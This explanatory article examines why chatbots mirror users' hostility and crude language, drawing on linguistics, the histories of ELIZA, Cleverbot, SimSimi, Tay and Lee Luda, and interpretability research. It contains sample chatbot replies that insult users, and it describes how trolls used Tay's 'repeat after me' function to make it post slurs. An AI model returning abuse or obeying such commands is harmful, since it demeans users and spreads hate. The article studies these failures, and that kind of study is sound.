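# How chatbots mirror their users' hostility and crude language

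## What it means for a chatbot to mirror its user

A chatbot mirrors its user when the user's messages lead it to reply in a more similar tone or wording. Chatbots often do this. Formal questions tend to draw formal answers, jokes draw jokes, and users who swear or threaten sometimes get the same back. Some mirroring is harmless and even welcome, but a chatbot that copies hostility can turn one bad-tempered message into a quarrel. Developers therefore have to decide how much of a user's manner their chatbot should pick up.

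If a user asks a chatbot to shorten a job application letter and the chatbot leaves out the user's most recent job, the user can complain in at least four ways.

| Manner | The user's complaint | A mirroring reply |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "The short version leaves out my last job. Could you put it back, please?" | "I'm sorry about that. Your last job is back in the second paragraph." |
| Crude but friendly | "Oh shit, you cut my last job, haha. Stick the damn thing back in?" | "Ha, shit, so I did. The damn thing's back, second paragraph." |
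| Hostile without swearing | "You left out my last job. A child would have known better. Is reading beyond you?" | "It is back in the second paragraph. A child would also have told me what to keep." |
| Hostile and crude | "You cut my last job, you useless piece of shit. Put it back." | "It's back, second paragraph. Next time tell me what to keep, you lazy shit." |

A chatbot that does not mirror its user would answer all four complaints much the same way: "Sorry, I shouldn't have cut that. Your last job is back in the second paragraph."

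Register is how formal or crude language is. The polite complaint and the sneer about the child have nearly the same register, since both use full sentences and no slang. Profanity means swear words, whether or not the speaker aims them at anyone. Hostility is language that attacks, demeans or threatens someone, with or without swear words. The friendly user swears twice but attacks nobody, while the user who asks whether reading is beyond the chatbot attacks it in formal language. A filter that looked only for swear words would flag the friendly message and miss the sneer.

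A chatbot can also mirror its user only in part. It could answer the last complaint with "Shit, my mistake, it's back in", which matches the user's crude language but not the hostility.

The mirroring and non-mirroring replies to the polite complaint are almost identical, so nobody could tell from that exchange whether the chatbot mirrors. A chatbot that swears at everyone poses the same problem, because its reply to the friendly user would look like mirroring even though the user's manner didn't cause the swearing. Mirroring means that the user's manner causes the chatbot's, so detecting it requires changing only the manner of a request and checking whether the manner of the reply changes too.

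### Flattery, obedience and habit

Mirroring concerns a reply's tone rather than its claims, though people sometimes confuse it with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them when the facts do not warrant it. For example, an angry user might accuse a chatbot of deleting the last job from a letter that never included it. A chatbot that answers "You are quite right, I do apologise for deleting it" is sycophantic but does not mirror the user, because it accepts a false claim while staying courteous. One that answers "Bullshit, that job was never in there" copies the user's tone while contradicting the user, so a developer who tested only for undue agreement would miss the swearing.

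A user may also ask for bad language. If a user politely writes "Please answer like a drunken sailor", a chatbot that swears is following an instruction rather than mirroring the user's tone. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) report a related distinction by the researcher Sundar between customisation, where users pick the features they want, and personalisation, where the technology adapts to users through decisions they do not see. Requested swearing is a form of customisation, while mirroring is closer to personalisation, because the user chose the tone of their own message but may not have thought about the tone of the reply.

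A chatbot may also swear for reasons unrelated to its user's language. A company may give its chatbot a foul-mouthed character that curses at polite and rude customers alike, or a flaw in training may cause occasional crude outbursts. The same swear word can therefore have different causes, and a transcript of a single exchange is seldom enough to identify the cause.

### Why people come to talk alike

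People also mirror each other. The best-known account is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues have developed since the early 1970s, at first to explain shifts in accent and language. Accommodating means adjusting one's language to a conversation partner. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe it as constant movement toward and away from others. In convergence, speakers become more similar to the person they are talking to, in anything from accent and speech rate to smiling. Giles and Ogay give the example of John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, who matched the formality of his language to that of four senators questioning him at the Watergate hearings of 1973. In divergence, speakers accentuate the differences. Maintenance is the separate term for keeping to one's own style whatever the other person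 does.

On this account, speakers converge mainly to win approval, because people tend to like those who resemble them. Convergence also makes the other person more predictable and easier to understand. But a student who starts to talk like a professor may impress the professor and seem like a traitor to fellow students. Divergence usually protects the speaker's standing in a group, which convergence can put at risk.

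In an experiment, learners of Welsh responded to an insult by diverging, or making their speech less like that of the person who insulted them. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991) describe how Richard Bourhis and Giles had a very English-sounding speaker put survey questions to people who valued their Welsh identity and were studying the language. When he asked why they were learning a "dying language with a dismal future", the learners broadened their Welsh accents compared with their answers to a neutral question, and some brought in Welsh words. One woman said nothing for a while and then quietly conjugated an obscene verb into the microphone.

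Replies that don't mirror the user can likewise take more than one form. Using the same even tone with everybody is called maintenance. A chatbot that becomes gentler than usual when a user turns nasty is diverging. People do this on purpose too. Giles and Ogay describe a professor who speaks softly to a loud student, hoping to draw the student toward a quieter style.

People generally expect a subordinate to adapt to a superior, and users may expect the same of a chatbot, since its service role is something like a subordinate's. Giles, Coupland and Coupland call a shift toward less prestigious speech, such as street language, "downward convergence". The reply "Ha, shit, so I did" would be an example. Listeners may warmly approve of such a shift, as the Japanese public did when Emperor Hirohito dropped his distant court style for the gentle, informal speech of ordinary people after Japan's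 defeat in the Second World War. But Giles and Ogay warn that students may find a professor's sudden colloquialisms suspicious or condescending.

Speakers can converge on one feature while they diverge on another. In Montreal in the 1970s, French Canadian shoppers would sometimes use fluent English to ask an English-speaking shop assistant for a French-speaking one. Giles and colleagues read this as convergence in the choice of language and dissociation in the message. Returning an insult in the insulter's own words also combines the two, since the wording converges while the message pushes the other person away. The desire for approval explains the friendly exchange of swear words about the letter fairly well, but it does not explain why anyone would answer "useless piece of shit" with "lazy shit".

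### Matching without noticing

Gallois, Ogay and Giles write in *Communication Accommodation Theory* (2005) that the choices behind accommodation may be conscious or nonconscious, and much of it does seem to escape the speaker's notice. In the University of Texas at Austin's *What mimicking one's language style may mean about the relationship* (2010), the psychologist James Pennebaker says it starts "a matter of seconds" after two people begin to talk, and his co-author Molly Ireland calls the process automatic.

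The best evidence concerns function words, which are short words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions that carry little meaning outside a sentence. *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (Ireland, Slatcher, Eastwick and colleagues, 2011) explains that these words are useful for studying mirroring because people use them all the time, process them quickly and largely without awareness, and depend little on the topic in choosing them. Two friends, one who works in an office and one who works in a quarry, will describe their days with different nouns and verbs, but they can still use pronouns and prepositions at similar rates. Language style matching measures this similarity by comparing how often each speaker uses nine classes of function word. Neither the speakers nor trained observers can detect this similarity by ear.

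Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002), in *Linguistic style matching in social interaction*, found that people match each other's linguistic style both across whole conversations and from one turn to the next. The evidence came from two experiments, with 130 and 32 students talking in pairs in private internet chat rooms, and from the official transcripts of Nixon's taped conversations with three of his aides. The degree of matching was unrelated to how well the participants or outside judges thought a conversation had gone. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker concluded that matching reflects engagement with the other person, but not necessarily rapport.

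The later study of couples gives mixed evidence that matching reflects rapport. Ireland and colleagues scored 40 four-minute speed dates for matching. Among the pairs with above-median matching, 33.3% both wanted to meet again, against 9.1% of the rest. The researchers also scored the instant messages that 86 dating couples exchanged over ten days. Three months later, 76.7% of the high-matching couples were still together, compared with 53.5% of the others. But matching was almost uncorrelated with how similar the speed daters felt to each other and with how satisfied the couples were. Ireland and colleagues suspect that people coordinate with partners they find engaging.

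The data are correlational, so they don't show whether matching improves a relationship or merely accompanies one that is going well. A high similarity score also doesn't establish that either person converged on the other. As *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* points out, two people may score as similar because they talked alike before they met. As with the polite complaint, similarity between a message and its reply proves little unless we know how the speaker would otherwise have talked.

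If engagement drives matching, people who dislike each other may match function words as readily as couples do, because people in a heated argument attend closely to each other's words. But function words are not abusive in themselves, and a high matching score can occur whether people are exchanging compliments or threats. Explaining hostility therefore requires something other than function-word matching.

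### Credits and debits

In *The principle of (im)politeness reciprocity*, the linguists Jonathan Culpeper and Vittorio Tantucci (2021) propose that people in conversation feel pressure, mainly moral, to match the politeness or impoliteness of others. They compare this to a balance sheet. A polite request creates a credit, which polite compliance pays back. An insult creates a debit, and a counter-insult of similar force settles the account. Everyday phrases such as "I owe you" and "you'll pay for this" use the same metaphor.

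Mirroring is familiar in polite conversation. Tantucci, Wang and Culpeper (2022), in *Reciprocity and epistemicity*, give the example of a guest who says "good night" at the end of an evening. The host is under pressure to say it back, and silence would seem markedly rude. People also match the degree of politeness. In British English, a plain "ok" is enough to answer a request that begins "Can you", but one that begins "I would be grateful if" calls for a little more, such as "ok, sure". Using corpus analysis and tests with informants, Culpeper and Tantucci found that matching was by far the most common pattern in exchanges involving requests, and that people perceived mismatches as clear deviations.

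People often return an insult by reusing its words. The expected answer to "you stupid idiot" is something like "no, *you* stupid idiot". Linguists call such reuse resonance and treat it as a sign of engagement, which fits with Niederhoffer and Pennebaker's conclusion about function words.

People do not always treat others as they have been treated. Someone with much more power can ignore the expectation to reciprocate, as a superior may when an inferior is polite. Someone who has been insulted may also refuse to return the insult and make the refusal plain. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper's study of ChatGPT in human disputes, treats taking the moral high ground as a meaningful departure from the principle of reciprocity. In their view, restraint stands out only because both parties know how people normally respond to an insult. A chatbot's calm answer to "you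 useless piece of shit" may therefore strike the user as pointed, whatever its developers intended.

For several years the claim about rudeness had little evidence behind it. Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025), in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, tested it on matched online and face-to-face interactions. They found that the principle applied to impoliteness as much as to politeness in both settings. They also found little difference in how much impoliteness occurred, contrary to the common view that people are ruder online. The settings differed in how impoliteness was distributed, including the part third parties played, how exchanges escalated and the role of sarcasm.

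The face-to-face material consists of five disputes over parking and driving, filmed by people present and posted on YouTube. The researchers scored every turn for impoliteness. Each conventional insulting or threatening formula adds two points, each taboo or negative word within it adds one, and aiming the remark at "you" adds one more. They also adjusted the score slightly for length. "Idiot" gets 3, "fucking idiot" 4 and "you fucking idiot" 5, so the insult counts for more than the swear word and the target combined.

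In one of the disputes, a woman is driving the wrong way through a British car park. A man filming her points this out, calls her "love" and threatens to have her arrested if she touches him, which scores 4.9. She tells him to stop taking "fucking pictures" (2.5), and he answers "No" (−1.3, because very short turns score below zero). A passer-by then tells the driver that her mouth is disgusting and that she should be ashamed, which scores 9.5. In her next turn, the driver only justifies herself, saying she had asked someone to move.

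Across the disputes, impoliteness tended to escalate, with each side roughly matching the other. When several people turned on one person, that person usually retaliated less. The driver did so at this point, although she retaliated later when the man and the passer-by kept attacking her. Five disputes are a small sample, and the uploaders had labelled the clips "rude" or "nasty". Quarrels that ended because somebody walked away were probably less likely to reach YouTube, so the clips may overstate how reliably people return abuse.

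Only about 9% of turns in the human disputes used what Tantucci and Culpeper call implicational impoliteness, which is rudeness by sarcasm or insinuation, without openly insulting words. Examples include "Thank you for ruining my day" and asking the chatbot whether reading is beyond it. Angry people tend to use ready-made insults, probably because sarcasm takes more thought. Replies to implied insults were on average less impolite than replies to open ones. But in a small earlier study of Culpeper's, people rated rude remarks that departed from conventional formulas as more impolite, other things being equal. A chatbot that replaces swear words with sarcasm may therefore be just as hostile.

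### The parts of a chatbot

Explanations of why people mirror each other appeal to the wish for approval, group loyalty and a sense of what people owe one another. An explanation of a chatbot's replies starts instead with how developers build it. They first train a base model on a vast body of text, including books, news and online forums, with the sole task of predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The base model can continue almost any text, including a quarrel, in a fitting style. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example replies. Human raters also rank alternative answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer, usually helpful and civil ones. Much of the chatbot's persona, its typical traits, values and manner, comes from this stage. The company that deploys the chatbot can adjust the persona with a system prompt, a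 set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The conversation also affects each reply, because the model computes it from the new message and as much of the earlier exchange as fits within its input limit.

A chatbot picks up the user's tone from the conversation. When it composes its tenth reply, its input still includes an insult from the third message, along with any insults it has produced itself. The conversation does not normally alter the trained model, so a chatbot that has become foul-mouthed with one user starts afresh with the next, unless its operator has added a memory that carries over between sessions or later trains the model on the transcripts. Researchers have begun to describe this adaptation within a conversation in terms used for people. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) found that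 models converge strongly on the style of a conversation, often more strongly than people do.

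## Scripted and learning chatbots, from ELIZA to Tay

Chatbots were repeating users' insults decades before large language models existed. The older programs are simple enough that one can often trace how a user's abusive word ended up in a reply. ELIZA rearranged the sentence the user had just typed, while Jabberwacky, Cleverbot and SimSimi looked up what earlier users had written. Microsoft promoted Tay as a bot that would learn from its conversations with the public, and withdrew it within a day.

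### ELIZA's rearranged sentences

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built ELIZA in the mid-1960s for people using a remote typewriter connected to a shared computer. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program itself had no built-in knowledge of English and worked from a script. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume that the therapist has a reason for asking.

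The script is a list of keywords, each with a rank and a set of rules. ELIZA scans a message from left to right for keywords and swaps pronouns as it goes, so that "you" becomes "I" and "my" becomes "your". It then tries the highest-ranked keyword's decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting the sentence into numbered parts. When a template fits, a reassembly rule builds the reply, usually from a stock phrase and one of the parts.

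If a user types "You are a useless piece of shit", ELIZA's pronoun swap turns it into "I are a useless piece of shit". The keyword is "you", and its first template does not match because it requires the words "I remind you of". The next template, (0 I ARE 0), does match, since each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It splits the sentence into four parts: an empty one, "I", "are" and "a useless piece of shit". The template's first reassembly rule in Weizenbaum's published script is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4), where 4 means the fourth part, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am a useless piece of shit" in capitals.

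Each time the same template fits, the program moves on to the next reassembly rule. A user who repeated the insult would get "Does it please you to believe I am a useless piece of shit", then "Do you sometimes wish you were a useless piece of shit", and then "Perhaps you would like to be a useless piece of shit". The last two replies turn the insult on the user. They come last because of the order of the rules in a list, though a reader of the transcript might think the program had lost its temper. A user who typed "You are very kind" four times would get the same sequence of replies, ending with "Perhaps you would like to be very kind".

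Nothing in the script represents rudeness. "Shit" is not a keyword, so it passes through like any other word, and it reaches the reply only if it falls in the part that the reassembly rule copies. The four complaints about the job application letter, from the polite one to the one that calls the chatbot a useless piece of shit, show how easily it can fall outside. All four contain the words "my last job", and "my" outranks "you". ELIZA also drops any opening phrase that has no keyword, such as "Oh shit", and deletes everything after the first comma or full stop that follows a keyword. Under the published rules, each complaint would get the same answer at the start of a session: "Your last job". (The users would have to leave out their question marks, which the MIT system read as a command to delete the line.)

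ELIZA may not mirror even a plain insult. It answers "You are a useless machine" with "Do computers worry you" because "machine" has a rank of 50, while "you" has a rank of zero. ELIZA therefore mirrors only some of the user's wording, and the user's tone has no effect on the reply.

ELIZA's script changes only when somebody edits it, and the program discards nearly everything a user types. It keeps a small store of sentences in which "my" is the top keyword. It may rework such a sentence, print it later in reply to a message without keywords, and then delete it. "My boyfriend is an idiot" could come back several turns later as "But your boyfriend is an idiot".

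The ELIZA that people used in the 1960s may not have exactly matched Weizenbaum's paper. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes a copy of the original code that lacks several functions in his paper, including the full system for stacking keywords, and that came with a simpler version of the therapist script. These differences could change particular replies, but neither version measures tone.

Weizenbaum hoped that a later program would "converse with many people and learn something from each of them".

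### Replies borrowed from earlier users

The British developer Rollo Carpenter built a chatbot, Jabberwacky, that did roughly that. It won the 2005 Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the program that judges found most convincingly human, and has been publicly available online as Cleverbot since 2008. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), it answers a message by searching hundreds of millions of past conversations for replies that people gave when the bot said something similar to them.

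For example, the bot might send "you're an idiot" to a woman in Leeds, who types back "takes one to know one". Months later, a man in Toronto types "you're such an idiot". If the Leeds exchange is the closest match, the bot sends him her retort. It looks like a reaction to his insult, and in a sense it is, but the woman wrote it in response to the bot.

A bot of this kind can therefore match a user's tone without any rule about tone, because it reuses replies from people who matched the tone of what was said to them. If people mostly answer insults with similar insults, as Culpeper and Tantucci's principle of reciprocity predicts, then most of the stored answers to an insult will probably be hostile. This can happen without swear words, since a sneer in formal English can lead the bot to reuse a reply somebody once gave to a similar sneer. The results will be uneven, though, because some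 people apologise when a chatbot insults them, and the program may pick one of those apologies instead.

*Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) cites an analysis of Jabberwacky's logs by Carpenter and Antonella De Angeli, a lecturer in interactive systems design. They found that 10% of the words people typed were related to insulting or offensive language. "Fuck" and its variants ranked ninth among the stems of content words. Times Higher Education reported that De Angeli also found that 11% of conversations were pornographic, even though Carpenter had programmed Jabberwacky to avoid sexual terms. De Angeli doubted that people having fun could explain all of it.

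Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015), in *Real conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared 100 Cleverbot conversations with 100 instant-messaging conversations between people. Brinkman and Grudin report that profanity appeared in 80% of the Cleverbot conversations and 15% of those between people. People also used more sexual words with Cleverbot, and those conversations lasted longer.

That is a large difference, but it is weak evidence of mirroring, because the share of conversations that contain a swear word doesn't show who swore first. People had also chosen their situations, and someone who opens Cleverbot to see what it will say is in a different mood from someone arranging to meet a friend. Brinkman and Grudin interpret the figures as disinhibition, meaning that people restrain themselves less when nobody is there to judge them. Cleverbot's own replies may also have provoked some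 of the swearing. Both explanations could be true, and together they would form a loop, because an obscene conversation with one user gives the bot more obscene lines to use on the next.

SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot that dates from 2002, let users teach it replies directly, without a conversation. Through its "teach" function, a user could enter a piece of text and the reply that SimSimi should give when anyone else typed it. In early 2017, Irish pupils used it to bully each other. BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* described children who typed in their own names and got back abuse that other users had written about them. SimSimi was then the most downloaded app in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*.

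When a child types their own name and gets abuse back, the chatbot is repeating another user's hostility from a shared store rather than mirroring the child. The child can't avoid the abuse by being polite, and can't easily find out who wrote it. Liam Hackett of the campaign group Ditch the Label told the BBC that this could make children paranoid, because the insult comes from a robot on behalf of somebody they can't identify.

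The company behind SimSimi disclaimed responsibility in its app-store description: "Things SimSimi says are totally taught by users and not intended by the developer" (quoted in The City's *The digital playground bully*, 2017). The company blocked Irish users on 29 March 2017, after a petition with 5,000 signatures, and showed them the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". Thailand had banned the app in 2012, after users taught it to insult the country's political leaders.

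Webwise, an Irish internet safety site, noted that SimSimi had a setting that switched off "bad words" and a way to report vulgar or bullying replies. But a word filter would miss a cruel remark in clean language, and a report comes only after somebody has read the remark. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* tested a stricter remedy on Safebot, another bot that learns its replies from users. Safebot stores each reply as a separate entry with a known author, so it can delete everything a particular person taught it. It did this to two people's replies after users flagged several of them as offensive.

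### Tay's first day

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It gave the bot the manner of a 19-year-old American woman and aimed it at people between 18 and 24. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quoted the launch pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". According to the blogger Hobson, Microsoft said that the bot's main source was public data that the team had anonymised and filtered, and that staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote some of its material.

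Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a software developer's blog, reconstructed the day from tweets and posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for organised trolling. A thread about Tay appeared on 4chan at 11:00. For almost six hours, the board's members baited the bot more or less at random, and got some laughs but did little damage. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.

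Tay later denied the Holocaust and called the game developer Zoë Quinn a whore. It signed off shortly after midnight, about sixteen hours after its release, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that by then it had sent more than 96,000 tweets and gained over 50,000 followers.

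Tay's "repeat after me" function is the simplest mechanism in this history. The bot repeats the user's phrase and doesn't need to store anything. It is following an instruction, as a chatbot does when asked to answer like a drunken sailor, so this is not mirroring. A polite user could have obtained the same slur with the same command. But Tay posted in public, and many people saw its tweets only as screenshots, which could leave out the command.

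The repeat function does not account for everything Tay tweeted. The Verge searched the tweets and concluded, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told Tay to repeat, but some of the weirder ones had come unprompted. In an example from the blog Exploring Possibility Space, someone asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais, and Tay brought in Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. The blogger thought Tay had clumsily recombined phrases from a large body of text. That text could equally have been Microsoft's original data or the day's tweets.

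That Thursday, Microsoft told reporters that Tay was a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", suggesting that learning was to blame. Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) quoted an email in which a spokesperson also described a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, said Microsoft was "deeply sorry", according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). In his post, Lee admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not name the repeat function as the cause.

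Microsoft disclosed that users had organised and that it had failed to prepare for what they did. It did not explain what Tay kept from a conversation, or whether one person's messages could change Tay's replies to someone else. Most accounts of Tay as a bot that learned to be racist rely on guesswork about these points. The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space, who had no access to Tay's code, at first wrote that Tay had absorbed the text people made it repeat and was reusing it. The blogger withdrew the claim the same day, after searching for examples and finding none.

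People closer to Microsoft have described Tay in different ways. On launch day, one of its developers told BuzzFeed that the more you talked to Tay, the better it would get at speaking to you (quoted in Walker, 2016). Taken literally, that means Tay would adapt to each person separately. An anonymous commenter on the blog, who said they had worked on Tay, called it a search engine. Brinkman, who works for Microsoft, and Grudin place it in the tradition of ELIZA, as a bot that repeated and elaborated on what people told it. There is strong evidence that Tay repeated users' words verbatim. Abuse from some users may also have changed how it answered others that day, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown this.

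On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. The bot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and the company took it down again. Later that year Microsoft released a more heavily guarded successor called Zo.

Smaller bots offer better examples of learning from live users, though the evidence is anecdotal. Anthony Garvan's 2014 game Bot or Not? asked players to guess whether they were chatting with a person or a program, and the program learned from its earlier conversations. In a post reported by NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, Garvan recalled that the bot started to go wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Exploring Possibility Space reprinted a comment from another developer, whose bot turned racist a day or two after its launch. The logs showed that a single vitriolic user was the source. The developer left the bot running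 to see whether it would recover, and after several months of conversations with other people it had improved, but it still made occasional racist remarks.

### Luda and the private messages

A chatbot can also pick up abusive language from people who have never talked to it. In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. Hundreds of thousands of people tried it. Users soon posted conversations in which Luda expressed disgust at lesbians and demeaned disabled people. Some replies included what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, after about three weeks.

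The material came from private conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Scatter Lab had kept them from another of its apps, which analysed people's relationships from their chats. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without proper consent. Luda picked its replies from a store of around 100 million messages by women in their twenties. In April 2021 the commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then a little over 90,000 US dollars.

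Some users goaded Luda with leading questions, much as others had goaded Tay. But Luda's replies were already stored before any of these users logged on, so blocking trolls would not have removed those replies. Private messages are also a risky source of replies because couples and close friends tease each other in terms that neither takes as an attack, and the same line can be plainly hostile when a chatbot sends it to a stranger.

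### Echo and learning across users

When someone abuses a chatbot, the abuse may affect the replies that person gets in the same conversation, which is an echo. The system may also store the abuse and use it on other people, which is learning across users. ELIZA could only echo. SimSimi's teach function carried abuse from one child to another, even when the second child had typed nothing hostile. Cleverbot's design allows both, since a hostile message retrieves a hostile answer and the system may store the new exchange.

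To test whether a chatbot learns across users, one person could swear at it for an hour, and then someone else could open a new conversation and ask a polite question. If the bot replies to the second person as it would have without the swearing, apart from chance variation, it has not learned across users. Nobody published such a test on Tay while it was running.

Present-day language models normally show only the echo, because a conversation leaves their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged.

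Memory features make the mirroring last longer. A chatbot with memory saves notes about a user or searches their old conversations, then adds this material to the input of a new one. Someone who swore at the chatbot last week may therefore find it coarser this week, even if they open with a polite question. The model's weights don't change, and the effect is limited to that user as long as the operator keeps each person's memory separate. If people share a memory, as in a team workspace, one person's abuse can again affect the chatbot's replies to the others. The same can happen in a public thread without any memory feature, because the model reads several people's posts before it replies. xAI partly blamed hostile user posts for the antisemitic posts its chatbot Grok made in July 2025.

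Developers can also reintroduce learning across users by training a later model on transcripts of conversations with the current one. This is slower than anything SimSimi did, which gives them time to remove abusive material first. Anything they miss is harder to remove after training, because what the model learns from it is spread across its weights instead of stored as a separate entry. An operator can delete a saved note or a stored reply, as Safebot's designers did with everything two users had taught it.

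## How a language model picks up the tone of a conversation

Cleverbot searched a store of old replies, so it could return an insult that somebody had once typed into it. A language model instead writes each reply one token at a time, predicting every token from the whole conversation so far, including any insults. This design explains much of the mirroring, although researchers have demonstrated only some of the steps and the rest are hypotheses.

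### One token at a time

To begin a reply, the model takes the conversation as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply | conversation) = P(w₁ | conversation) × P(w₂ | conversation, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | conversation, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

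Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the reply, and the upright bar means "given".

A hostile opening such as "Screw" is probably more likely after the complaint about the job application letter that ends "you useless piece of shit. Put it back." than after the polite complaint, though "Sorry" may well be the most likely first word. If the software picks "Screw", that word joins the input too, and the rest of the reply is more likely to be hostile because few courteous sentences begin that way.

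Training adjusts a base model's weights to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. If people in that text tend to answer rudeness with rudeness, as Culpeper and Tantucci's principle of reciprocity predicts, training favours weights that make a hostile reply more likely after a hostile message, because a model that ignored the first message's rudeness would predict the reply badly. This explanation doesn't require the model to want approval or feel obliged to reciprocate.

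Blevins and colleagues suggest a somewhat different cause. Much training text consists of complete documents by one author, written in a similar style throughout, so a model learns to continue in the style of the text it is given. The two explanations lead to different expectations. If a model has learned that people return insults, a user who writes "you useless piece of shit" should get more abuse than one who writes "Oh shit, you cut my last job, haha". If it has learned only that crude text stays crude, both should get about the same amount of swearing.

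The model certainly computes its reply from the conversation, because that is how the software works, but the claims about training text are hypotheses. Researchers could test them directly by training one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without the rude answers to rude messages, then comparing how they respond to insults.

### Copying earlier words

Part of the mechanism lies in the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the point where the model is predicting the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "waxwing", which a model may read as the three tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the text reaches a second "w", the head makes "ax" more probable because it followed the first. By the same process,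 if "you useless piece" appeared earlier in the conversation, a reply that reaches "you useless" would become more likely to continue with "piece".

Feucht and colleagues also found heads that copy whole words or their meanings. They located these meaning-copying heads, along with token-copying heads, in four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. A model could no longer copy nonsense strings after they disabled its token-copying heads, but it could still translate a list of words. Disabling the meaning-copying heads instead made it worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. The results were less clear for one of the four models, Pythia. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama 2 produced a fair paraphrase when told to repeat a sentence word for word. A user's "useless" could therefore reach the reply unchanged through the token-copying heads,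 or as "worthless" through the meaning-copying heads.

Other experiments confirm that induction heads help models use earlier text. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all of them left two small models performing at chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did much worse, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

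Induction heads do not work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small open models, disabling the top induction head harmed copying no more than disabling the same layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that earlier examples set, mattered more than induction heads when a model had to learn a task from a few examples. A run of traded insults might work like such a set of examples, but that is speculation.

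None of these experiments used insults. Copying could also explain only part of a hostile reply, because a civil reply can repeat the user's insult just as closely. Copying would help a model produce "no, *you* stupid idiot", but it would also help it produce "I'm sorry you think I'm a useless piece of shit", which is rather like ELIZA's answers.

Psychologists use the broader term "priming" for the way a word or construction makes its own reuse more likely. Someone who has just read "gave the client the letter" is more likely to write "sent the boss a note" than "sent a note to the boss". *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) cites experiments by Cai and colleagues that found this effect in ChatGPT and in Vicuna, an open model. These experiments demonstrate priming in language models, though the term only describes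 the behaviour and does not explain it.

### Registering the user's tone

A model needs more than a list of rude words to mirror the contempt in "A child would have known better", which contains no swear word. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether models register emotion in text that doesn't name any, using 96 short scenes without emotion words. One described a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photo beside a small urn. Keeman trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers a network computes as it makes a prediction. In all six models tested, the probes separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly. They identified the specific emotion slightly less accurately than in passages that contained words like "furious". The probes worked as well on base models as on their post-trained versions, which suggests that the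 ability comes from learning to predict text.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) found that the emotional tone of an opening stays detectable in the network for hundreds of tokens. That would cover an exchange or two with a chatbot that writes long replies. The probes had trouble telling anger from disgust. A Qwen model supplied the emotion labels, and several of the models tested were also Qwen models, so the probes' agreement with the labels may be overstated.

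A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered a small Llama model's internal activity directly. They first told it to respond with different emotions, such as anger and sadness, and worked out how its activity differed between them. Then they removed the instruction and added the pattern for one emotion back in. The reply showed the intended emotion in 91% of test cases, and in over 99% when they adjusted the particular neurons and attention heads they had identified as responsible. Disabling four neurons in each layer weakened the emotion sharply, and disabling 128 weakened it only slightly more.

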